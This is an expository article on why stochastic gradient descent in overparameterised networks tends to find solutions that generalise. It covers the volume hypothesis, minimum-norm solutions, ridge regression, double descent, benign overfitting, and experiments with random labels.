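# Does stochastic gradient descent find solutions that generalise rather than overfit?

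## The question and how it can be tested

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label for that image. The output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, as well as on the input. The network computes it through successive layers of simple units. The number of units in a layer is the network's width, the number of layers is its depth, and increasing either adds parameters. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data in many different ways. Some of these fits also predict new data well, while others predict it terribly. SGD usually finds one that predicts well, and researchers disagree about why.

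Training starts from a measure of how badly the network fits its examples, the training loss. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the usual formula is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct label of example i; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, N is the number of training examples, and p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss approaches zero as the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct label of every example. Training error is cruder: it is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the same share on examples from the same source that played no part in training. A parameter setting that fits every training example is an interpolating solution. A solution with low training loss is a generalising minimum if its test error is low too, and an overfitted minimum if its test error is high.

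SGD begins at random parameters and repeats one small step many times:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

Here B is a random batch of training examples, ∇L_B is the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest), and η is the step size. Full-batch gradient descent computes each step on the whole training set, which removes the sampling noise. Both rules use only the training data, so practitioners often add explicit regularisation, which is anything intended to discourage overfitting. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which pulls them towards zero. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples, such as cropped images, and early stopping ends training before the network fits the training data as closely as it could.

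### Good and bad solutions side by side

Solutions that overfit badly can lie close to the path SGD takes. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this on a small two-class problem in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. Ordinary SGD reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. They then restarted training from points along SGD's path, adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on extra examples. Near every one of those points, they found parameters with almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where random guessing would give 50%.

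SGD does not make every model with spare parameters generalise, either. Huang and colleagues used it to train a neural network with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the network scored 92% on test images and the linear model 49%. Any explanation of generalisation therefore has to involve the kind of model as well as the training rule.

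Discussions of this question often merge three separate claims. The volume claim is that generalising solutions take up more of parameter space than overfitted ones. The reachability claim is that the usual starting points mostly lead to generalising solutions. The regularisation claim is that weight decay and similar additions steer training towards generalising solutions. All three could hold for one network, and any of them could fail while the others held.

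### Why volume replaces counting

The volume claim compares the volumes of sets of solutions rather than the number of solutions, because the solutions of an overparameterised model usually cannot be counted. In the smallest case, with two parameters and one training example that requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, the solutions form a line. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version, in which the only requirement is that D parameters sum to one and the solutions fill a flat surface of D − 1 dimensions.

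Something similar holds for neural networks. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) considered networks with smooth units and n parameters that fit d examples exactly, each with a single number to predict. He proved that when n exceeds d, the exact solutions form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. Each example supplies one equation, which removes one dimension. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples would therefore have a solution surface of 950,000 dimensions. If good and bad solutions both form continuous pieces of this surface, there are infinitely many of each.

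Sets of solutions can be compared by volume, but a surface of exact solutions has no volume, just as a line on paper has no area, so randomly drawn parameters would land on it with probability zero. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) therefore accept any parameters whose training loss falls below a small threshold, which thickens the surface into a region. Classification often needs no such threshold, because a label is right whenever the correct class outscores the others, and small enough changes to the parameters in any direction preserve that.

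The other adjustment deals with infinite volumes. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) noticed that some pixels were blank in every image of the handwritten digits they used. The parameters attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the result, so the ordinary volume is infinite. The remedy is to measure volume by a prior, the probability distribution from which random parameters are drawn. The volume of a region is then the chance that a random draw lands in it. This chance depends on the prior as well as the network, so a statement about volume is incomplete unless it names the prior.

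With these adjustments the volume hypothesis becomes a statement about a conditional probability:

P(low test error given zero training error) is close to 1, for parameters drawn from the prior.

Suppose that ten in every ten million random draws fit the training data, and that nine of those ten also generalise. The probability that a draw generalises, given that it fits, is then 0.9. It doesn't matter that so few draws fit, because the hypothesis concerns only those that do. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, use a closely related quantity, the average test error given zero training error.

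In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object to treating the hypothesis as a basic explanation. They point out that whether a solution generalises depends on the data it is later given as well as on the training set. In their view, the more fundamental fact would be that random networks tend to compute simple functions, which would explain why generalising solutions take up a large volume on tasks where simple functions are correct. That seems right, and it means that a measured volume applies only to the task on which it was measured.

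### What high dimension does to volume

Small differences in width become enormous differences in volume when there are many parameters. Let one region be 10% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions and equal to it in all the rest. Its volume is larger by a factor of

1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁴¹.

A region 10% wider in all 269,722 directions of the CIFAR-10 network above has a volume larger by a factor with more than 11,000 digits. Huang and colleagues base their explanation of generalisation on this effect. The chance that a random search hits a region scales with the region's volume, so solutions that look only a little wider in a plot can be far more likely to be found.

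By the same arithmetic, a plot of the loss along one or two directions cannot show which region is larger. Suppose the first region is 10% wider in 1,000 directions but 10% narrower in another 1,000. A plot along one of the wider directions would make it look larger, but its volume is only (1.1 × 0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, times that of the second region.

The size of one region also doesn't determine the total volume of all regions of its kind. This matters because the name "volume hypothesis" is also used for a second claim, that gradient descent favours solutions with a large local volume. To define local volume, Scherlis and Belrose start at a trained network and move away from it in a straight line in every direction until the loss, or the change in the network's outputs, passes a threshold. The local volume is the size, under the prior, of the neighbourhood this covers.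 *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) similarly assumes that gradient descent is biased towards large-volume minima, which it equates with flat ones, where the loss rises little when the parameters change.

Pakman and colleagues distinguish these formulations from their own definition, the conditional probability above, because the two can disagree. If one generalising region has volume 1 and a million overfitted regions have volume 0.001 each, the generalising region has by far the largest local volume, but the overfitted regions together have 1,000 times as much. A random interpolating solution would then almost certainly be overfitted. The reverse is also possible, since a class of solutions can dominate through many small regions, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. So a measurement showing that good networks sit in larger neighbourhoods supports the local version,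 but it doesn't determine the conditional probability unless we also know how many neighbourhoods of each kind there are.

### Where training starts and where it ends

SGD starts from randomly drawn parameters and then updates them, so its final parameters are not themselves a random draw. How likely SGD is to reach a given solution therefore depends on the volume of that solution's basin of attraction, the set of all starting points from which training leads to it. Researchers use "basin" both for this set and for the low-loss region at the bottom of it, which is one reason the claims get merged.

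Gradient descent and random sampling can favour very different solutions, even with one parameter. Suppose the starting value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the loss has two valleys. The left valley stretches from 0 to 8, but its low-loss floor is only 0.1 wide. The right valley stretches from 8 to 10 and has a floor 1 unit wide. If values were drawn at random until one had low loss, that value would come from the right-hand floor ten times out of eleven. Gradient descent with small steps would end in the left valley in 80% of runs, because 80% of starting values lie there.

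Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that separates the two influences. The probability that training ends in a region equals the region's volume under the prior multiplied by its density, which is the average factor by which training has made points in that region more likely than they were under the prior. In the example, the left floor has volume 0.01 and density 80, and the right floor has volume 0.1 and density 2. The right has 10 times the volume, but the left has 40 times the density, so training is 4 times as likely to end on the left. Under the strongest version of the volume hypothesis that they discuss, all regions with equal training loss have the same density. They consider that version probably false for real networks. They find a milder version more plausible, in which the volume ratio between suitably chosen good and bad regions outweighs the density ratio.

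Wu, Zhu and E (2017) made the reachability claim in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, conjecturing that the basins of attraction of good solutions fill nearly all of the space from which training starts. They trained two image classifiers from four kinds of random starting point, six times each, and in every case training ended at a good solution. This is evidence that good basins are large under ordinary starting distributions. But the claim explains little, because it largely restates the observation that random starts nearly always lead to good solutions. It is still necessary to explain why those basins are large, and whether the low-loss regions inside them are large too.

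### Removing one cause at a time

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis removes the optimiser. In guess and check, the experimenter draws all of a network's parameters from the prior, discards the network if it makes any mistake on the training data, and repeats until one fits. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, used this procedure on small problems and is the source of the name "volume hypothesis". As Alexander and colleagues explain, the resulting network is statistically the same as a single draw from the prior conditioned on fitting the data. The average test error over many such networks therefore estimates the quantity that Peleg and Hein wrote down, and experimenters can run SGD on the same architecture and data for comparison.

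If guess and check generalises as well as SGD, then gradient descent is unnecessary for good generalisation on that problem. This does not fully establish that SGD succeeds because of volume, since SGD could reach equally good solutions for another reason. If SGD generalises better, we can conclude more firmly that it finds unusually good solutions among those that fit, and that something about the optimisation must account for the difference. Peleg and Hein left out weight decay and data augmentation in this comparison so that a gap would not merely reflect regularisation.

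Guess and check takes too many attempts to be practical for ordinary training sets. A function that assigned two labels by coin toss would fit n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, so finding a fit would take about 65,000 attempts on average for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. Real networks deviate from this baseline, but the number of attempts still rises steeply with the number of examples.

Explicit regularisation is much easier to test, because an experimenter can switch it off. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using several image classifiers that could also fit random labels. One of them, a small version of the Inception network, scored 89.05% on CIFAR-10 test images with weight decay and random cropping, and 85.75% with neither. Training accuracy was 100% both times. Guessing would give 10%, so the network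 kept most of its ability to generalise. The comparison may not have removed all regularisation, though, because other parts of the set-up can act as regularisers. When Zhang and colleagues also removed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, test accuracy fell to 82%.

Testing reachability requires changing the starting point. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks on randomly labelled images, then continued from there with the correct labels. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, plain SGD reached 84.8% test accuracy from an ordinary random start and 56.0% from the random-label start, with perfect training accuracy in both cases. The network and the final training data were the same, and therefore so were the volumes of good and bad solutions, which means that volume alone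 cannot determine where SGD ends.

Liu and colleagues then added weight decay and data augmentation. Test accuracy rose by about 10 points to 94.7% from the ordinary start, and by about 38 points to 94.2% from the bad one. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and adds no penalty, also undid most of the damage on its own, bringing accuracy from the bad start to 89.0%. How much explicit regularisation helps therefore depends on where training begins, and changing the optimiser can provide some of the same benefit.

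## Linear regression, where the chosen solution can be calculated

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. When it has more weights than training examples, it is overparameterised in the same sense as a neural network, but it is simple enough that we can calculate exactly where gradient descent stops. We can therefore also calculate what the starting point, the prior and weight decay each contribute to the solution.

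The smallest useful case has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and the label 5. Two weights fit it if

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

The pairs (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit, as does every other point on the line through them.

### Where gradient descent stops

Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Its gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with step size 0.1, gradient descent goes to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), halving the error each time as it approaches (1, 2). Starting from (2, 0), it approaches (2.6, 1.2) instead. Gradient descent never moves along the perpendicular direction (2, −1), because moving that way would not change the prediction on the training example.

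The general case works the same way. Put the inputs of the n training examples in the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, and let there be d weights, with d larger than n. Assume that no example's inputs are a weighted sum of the others'. The gradient of ½‖Xw − y‖² is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Now split the starting point w₀ into a part that is also a weighted sum of the training inputs and a perpendicular part, w₀⊥. Gradient descent adjusts the first part until the data fit and never touches the second, so it stops at

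w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y + w₀⊥ = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀).

The term Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y is the minimum-norm solution, the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Every other interpolating solution equals this one plus a perpendicular part, so its norm is larger. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) that the endpoint is also the solution closest to the starting point, provided the step size is small enough for training to converge.

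Random batches make no difference to this result. The gradient on a batch is a weighted sum of the inputs in that batch, so SGD, like full-batch gradient descent, can only move along combinations of the training inputs. *Fit without fear* (2021) uses this fact to show that both methods reach the minimum-norm solution when they start at zero. Sampling noise changes only the path to that solution, so it cannot explain why SGD generalises in this model.

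### Random sampling gives the same solutions

Guess and check can be analysed exactly here too. Suppose the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The distribution we need is the prior conditioned on Xw = y. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes*, prove a rule for such cases, known as Matheron's rule. If a and b are jointly normal with mean zero, then a conditioned on b = β has the same distribution as

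a + Cov(a, b) Cov(b, b)⁻¹ (β − b).

Let a be the random weights w₀, let b be their predictions Xw₀, and let β be the labels y. The two covariances are s²Xᵀ and s²XXᵀ, so s² cancels and the rule gives

w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀).

This is exactly the endpoint of gradient descent started at w₀. The prior spreads equally in all directions, so the component of w₀ in the span of the training inputs is independent of the perpendicular component. Conditioning on the data therefore fixes the first component but doesn't change the distribution of the second. Gradient descent sets the first component to the same value and leaves the second unchanged.

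Gradient descent started from the prior therefore has the same average test error as guess and check, and that error can be very large. If new inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error on a new example, ignoring label noise, is the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. The unconstrained part of the starting point adds (d − n)s² to this on average. With 1,000 weights, 100 examples and s = 1, it adds 900. Always predicting zero would have an error of 1 if the squared true weights sum to 1. If the prior variance is reduced to one over the number of weights, a common choice for the last layer of a neural network, the unconstrained part still adds 0.9.

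In linear regression, SGD behaves like a random draw from the interpolating solutions, but this doesn't make the solution it draws a good one. The equivalence also doesn't carry over to neural networks in general. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain that it holds for a very wide network if only the last layer is trained, since the output is linear in those weights. It fails when all layers are trained, even in the limit of infinite width, because the random starting function doesn't reflect how the earlier layers contribute to the training updates. They had to add a fixed random function to each network to restore the equivalence. The broader claim that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling therefore needs separate evidence.

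### Starting near zero, or adding weight decay

The unconstrained part is zero if training starts at zero, and negligible if it starts close to zero. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) shows that the unconstrained part is also zero if training starts at any weighted sum of the training inputs. None of this requires a penalty in the loss.

Gradient descent from a small start finds better solutions than random sampling from a wider prior because its starting weights come from a narrower prior. The equivalence holds for every value of s, so guess and check with an equally narrow prior would find the same near-minimum-norm solutions, but it would take far too many attempts to be practical. With s = 0.1, the sum w₁ + 2w₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a random draw would have to land 22 standard deviations from the mean to produce a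 5. Gradient descent gets there in a few steps, so its advantage over guess and check with the same prior is speed.

Weight decay removes the unconstrained part from any starting point. Adding ½λ‖w‖² to the loss multiplies the perpendicular part by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the step size, so it shrinks towards zero. The weights then settle at

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y,

which approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ becomes small. Statisticians call this ridge regression. In the example, λ = 0.05 gives (0.99, 1.98) from every start. It can be slow, though. With step size 0.1, the fit to the data is 99% complete after about seven steps, while removing 99% of the unconstrained part takes about 920. A run that stops as soon as the training error is tiny would keep nearly all of it.

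This is a simple model of how explicit regularisation can overcome a bad starting point, as weight decay and data augmentation together did for Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18. The mechanism may differ there because a ResNet is not linear.

### When the smallest solution is the wrong one

If the true weights are (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution is exactly right after a single training example. If they are (3, 1), the training example is identical, so gradient descent from zero still gives (1, 2), and the model is wrong on nearly every new input. For inputs 1 and 0, it predicts 1 when the answer is 3. A preference for small weights therefore helps only when the true weights happen to be close to the minimum-norm solution.

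The preference also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the first input is multiplied by √6, so that the training example has inputs √6 and 2. The minimum-norm solution in these units, converted back to the original ones, is (3, 1). The model can still compute the same functions and the training rule is the same, but gradient descent now gets the second task right and the first one wrong. The implicit bias therefore depends partly on how the inputs are represented.

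In high dimensions, a mismatch causes large errors even without label noise. If all d inputs vary equally and independently, n examples capture on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of the true weights. With 100 examples and 1,000 weights, the minimum-norm solution therefore misses 90% of it on average. Its error is far lower than with the random start at s = 1, but only slightly lower than that of always predicting zero.

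### Label noise and double descent

Real labels usually contain errors, and an interpolating solution has to fit those as well. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied the effect in linear regression with independent normal inputs of variance 1 and label noise of variance σ². Their formula for the expected test error depends on the singular values γᵢ of X, which measure how much the training inputs vary in each of a set of perpendicular directions. For the minimum-norm solution with fewer examples than weights, it reduces to

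σ² + ‖w*‖²(1 − n/d) + σ² E[Σ 1/γᵢ²],

where w* is the vector of true weights. The first term is the noise in the test labels, the second is the part of the truth that the examples miss, and the third is the damage from fitting the noise.

The third term becomes very large when n is close to d. The matrix X is then nearly square, and some direction is likely to have a tiny singular value, meaning that the training inputs hardly vary along it. Fitting a label error in that direction requires a very large weight. If the singular value γ is 0.01 and the label error is 0.5, the weight is off by 50. When there are many more weights than examples, the training inputs are closer to perpendicular to one another, so the tiny singular values disappear and the third term shrinks again.

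As the number of weights grows, test error can therefore fall, rise to a peak near d = n, and fall a second time, which is why researchers call the pattern double descent. The same peak appears when the number of weights stays fixed and the number of examples grows, so extra data can make predictions worse. One of the cases that Nakkiran and colleagues plotted has 500 weights, σ = 0.5 and ‖w*‖ = 1. Their formulas, combined with standard results about random matrices, give roughly these expected squared errors:

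| Training examples | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 490 | 13.9 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A model that learned nothing and always predicted zero would have an error of 1.25. With 490 examples, the unpenalised model's error is about 11 times that.

The ridge penalty works because it replaces division by γ with multiplication by γ/(γ² + λ), which stays small when γ does. Nakkiran and colleagues calculated that the best λ in this setting is dσ²/‖w*‖², or 125 in the example, whatever the number of training examples. They proved that with this λ the expected test error never rises as examples are added. They proved a similar result for models of increasing size, where each model sees a random projection of the inputs. However, they also constructed a case with non-normal inputs and uneven noise in which adding examples raises the expected test error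 even with the best ridge penalty. In practice σ and w* are unknown, so λ has to be tuned on held-out data.

At the peak, n equals d and there is only one interpolating solution, so gradient descent and random sampling would give the same result. Neither implicit bias nor volume could therefore have improved the prediction. A better prediction requires giving up the exact fit, which explicit regularisation does.

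### When fitting noise does little harm

There are also problems where a model can fit every noisy label and still predict almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm solution. Their answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions. List these variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on (these are not ridge penalties). The noise adds to the test error an amount proportional to

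σ²(k/n + n/R), where R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with both sums over i > k.

Here k is the number of strong directions, the highest-variance ones that must be set aside before the remaining variance is spread widely enough compared with n. R is roughly the number of weak directions if they all have similar variance. Fitting noise adds little error on new data when there are far fewer strong directions than training examples and far more weak ones.

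Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the inputs have variance 1 in 10 directions and variance 0.0001 in another 100,000. Then k/n and n/R are both 0.01, so the label noise adds about 2% of σ² to the test error, up to a constant factor. Each training example has a nearly unique pattern across the low-variance directions, which the model can use to fit that example's label error. A new input has a different pattern, so the fitted errors hardly affect its prediction.

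The variances of the weak directions add up to 10, so these directions contribute a matrix to XXᵀ that is close to 10 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. In the strong directions, the minimum-norm solution is therefore approximately a ridge regression solution with λ = 10, even though no penalty was added.

Having many parameters is not enough for this. If all 100,000 directions had equal variance, fitting noise would still add little error, but 1,000 examples would capture only 1% of the true signal. Bartlett and colleagues therefore require the total variance, divided by the largest single variance, to be small compared with n. The result also applies only to the minimum-norm solution. In the example with 10 strong directions, starting gradient descent from random weights with s = 1 would add about 10 to the expected squared error, far more than fitting the noise adds.

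Bartlett and colleagues are cautious about applying their result to neural networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, but the inputs to those linear models violate the independence assumption in the proof. Extending the result to deep networks was an open problem when they wrote.

### Classification has a preference of its own

In classification, gradient descent and random sampling give different results even for a linear model. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector puts every training example on the correct side of a boundary. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), never reaches zero. Doubling a weight vector that separates the data lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the weights, and only their direction can converge.

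Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. As the weights grow, examples far from the boundary contribute exponentially less to the gradient than the nearest ones, so nearly all later updates come from the nearest examples, and these determine the final direction.

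Unlike in regression, the starting point eventually stops mattering, because it is fixed while the weights grow without limit. But this takes a very long time. Soudry and colleagues found that the direction of the weights converges much more slowly than the loss, at only a logarithmic rate, which may explain why it can help to continue training long after the training error has reached zero.

Guess and check does not favour large margins. With a single training example at (1, 2) labelled +1, random weights that classify it correctly can point anywhere in a half-circle, on average 45 degrees away from (1, 2). Gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 2) itself. Standard theory gives better generalisation guarantees for separators with larger margins, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this to explain why gradient descent generalises here. Those guarantees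 are useful only if the data allow a large margin, which again depends on how the inputs are represented.

### Step size and noise in diagonal linear networks

In plain linear regression, the step size and the batch noise do not affect the endpoint as long as training converges. They do affect it in a diagonal linear network, which still makes linear predictions but expresses each weight as a product of two parameters, uᵢvᵢ, or a difference of two squares, uᵢ² − vᵢ². The gradient for each parameter then depends on the current size of the parameters, so large ones grow faster than small ones.

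For the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, plain gradient descent from zero gives w = (1, 2). The result changes if we set w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² and train u₁ and u₂ instead, starting both at 0.01 and taking extremely small steps. Because the second input is twice the first, log u₂ grows twice as fast as log u₁, and training ends near w = (0.016, 2.49). Training with the new parameters tends to produce sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. Small starting values play a related role in matrix factorisation.

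In diagonal linear networks, noise and step size can affect which solution training finds. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that large steps can systematically improve SGD on sparse regression while making full-batch gradient descent worse. It also discusses other experiments suggesting that large steps may not be enough to produce sparse solutions without the noise from random batches. If so, the benefit comes from combining large steps with that noise, and results about step size in full-batch training may not carry over to SGD.

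The paper's own theorems describe SGD at realistic step sizes. As the number of dimensions grows, the randomness averages out, and a deterministic equation predicts both the test error and the curvature of the loss throughout training. In simulations with varying step sizes, the error sometimes rose sharply while the curvature dropped. This doesn't show that SGD tends towards flat solutions that generalise, because the version studied draws a fresh example at every step and so has no fixed training set to overfit.

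### Are neural networks special?

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models can be explained without appealing to anything specific to neural networks. He attributes them to a flexible model combined with what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others.

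Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of each term. A 150th-order polynomial with this penalty fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. A penalised 15th-order polynomial did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one, on every problem and at every amount of data he tried. Like rescaling the inputs in the two-weight example, the penalty favours some solutions over others. Wilson also points out that a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that isn't a neural network, can fit CIFAR-10 images with partly random labels and still generalise reasonably well.

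He supports the argument with a long-established bound. Give every possible solution h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every solution has

test error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n].

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a solution with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has a test error at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. For a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the limit rises to about 26 points. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, so a huge model can have a good guarantee if training finds a solution with high prior probability. The bound doesn't explain why training would find such a solution.

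Wilson explains generalisation largely by the volume of flat solutions, which tend to be simple. He argues that adding parameters increases their relative volume, and that the biases of stochastic optimisers can help but are not necessary for respectable generalisation. He also applies the flatness explanation of double descent to linear models, but the curvature of the squared loss is XᵀX at every point, so all interpolating solutions of a given linear regression are equally flat, and flatness cannot favour (1, 2) over (3, 1). Adding weights with a fixed prior variance also makes a random interpolating solution worse, because the unconstrained part adds (d − n)s². The second descent in linear regression depends on choosing the minimum-norm solution, as Wilson's account of the linear case assumes, and that choice comes from small initial weights, a penalty or a prior concentrated near zero.

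## Training on random labels

We can calculate which solution gradient descent will reach in linear regression, but not yet in deep networks, so researchers change the training data and observe the effect. One of the most informative changes is to make the labels random. No rule then connects the images to their labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising each image's label.

### Networks that fit noise

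Zhang and colleagues trained four main networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The small Inception network and a small version of AlexNet were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no such structure. One had a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other had three. Each of the four networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. The researchers gave every image a random label, kept it fixed throughout training, and did not change the training settings. Every network fitted at least 99.3% of the random labels. Test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing.

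They also scrambled the images, using either one rearrangement of the pixels for the whole dataset or a different one for each image. In another variant, they replaced the images with pure noise. Inception fitted all of these. It began to converge sooner on noise images than on real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without retuning.

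This is a problem for explanations based on what a model can represent. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure, is how closely the best-fitting model in a class agrees with random ±1 labels, on average. Test error is at most the training error plus this complexity plus a small term. If the class can fit any random labels, the complexity is about 1 and the bound allows any test error. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their smallest network.

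Training on a mix of true and random labels shows that the ordinary task has overfitted minima. Purely random labels can't show this on their own, because no solution could have predicted new random labels with more than 10% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that networks fitted the mixtures perfectly at every noise level, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. If 5,000 images keep their true labels and another 45,000 get random ones, the trained network fits the 5,000 perfectly but predicts new images poorly. SGD therefore reaches overfitted minima when other training data push it there, and researchers make poisoned networks in the same way.

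### With and without the regularisers

On the true labels, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay on all of these networks, and of random cropping on Inception and AlexNet. Training accuracy was at least 99.8% every time. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Neither | Weight decay | Cropping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75 | 86.03 | 89.31 | 89.05 |
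| Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00 | 83.00 | – | – |
| AlexNet | 76.07 | 77.36 | 79.66 | 81.22 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 53.35 | – | – |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 50.51 | 50.39 | – | – |

Like Inception, the other networks keep most of their accuracy without the regularisers. The choice of network affects accuracy far more than the regularisers do. With neither regulariser, Inception's test accuracy is 33 percentage points higher than the three-layer MLP's, although the MLP has slightly more parameters and both fit the training set perfectly.

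Regularisation still improves generalisation. On CIFAR-10, removing both regularisers raised Inception's error from 10.95% to 14.25%, or about 30% more mistakes. The effect was much larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 77.8% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), 73.0% with augmentation alone, 67.2% with weight decay alone and 59.8% with none of them. Removing all three nearly doubled the error rate, though accuracy was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Even the runs in the "neither" column didn't use plain SGD, because all the CIFAR-10 runs used momentum and a shrinking step size.

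Regularisers didn't reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of random labels. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels, so weight decay did affect what that network could fit.

### Does generalisation need rethinking?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that no existing formal measure explained why such large networks count as simple. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, their 2021 restatement, proposed the test that a measure cannot explain generalisation if it comes out the same for real and random labels. Wilson replies that bounds based on a prior over solutions have passed this test for years. Such bounds are informative for networks trained on real handwritten digits but not for networks trained on noisy ones. For one CIFAR-10 model with millions of parameters,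 such a bound guarantees a test error of at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, are more sceptical of explanations that appeal to simplicity. Classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. In many newer accounts, simplicity instead means a property of the one trained model, such as small weights, and its benefit is assumed without proof. Zhang and colleagues had already found that smaller weights do not always go with lower test error. On handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the norm of the minimum-norm linear solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. Wilson's bounds come with a theorem, so they are better supported than explanations that rely on this assumption about simplicity.

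### Patterns before noise

A network that can memorise might be memorising real data too. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise. They trained an MLP from 100 random starts, each time for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, error rates varied between examples by about as much as chance would produce if all were equally hard. Real data evidently contain patterns that make some examples easy to learn from nearly any start.

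They also measured the complexity of the learned functions using the critical sample ratio. This is the share of images whose predicted class can be changed by altering each pixel value by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255. A high ratio means that many images lie close to a boundary between classes. The ratio rose during training on every dataset and was higher for networks trained on noise. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the inner layers also differ, ending up with low rank (few independent directions) after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random labels.

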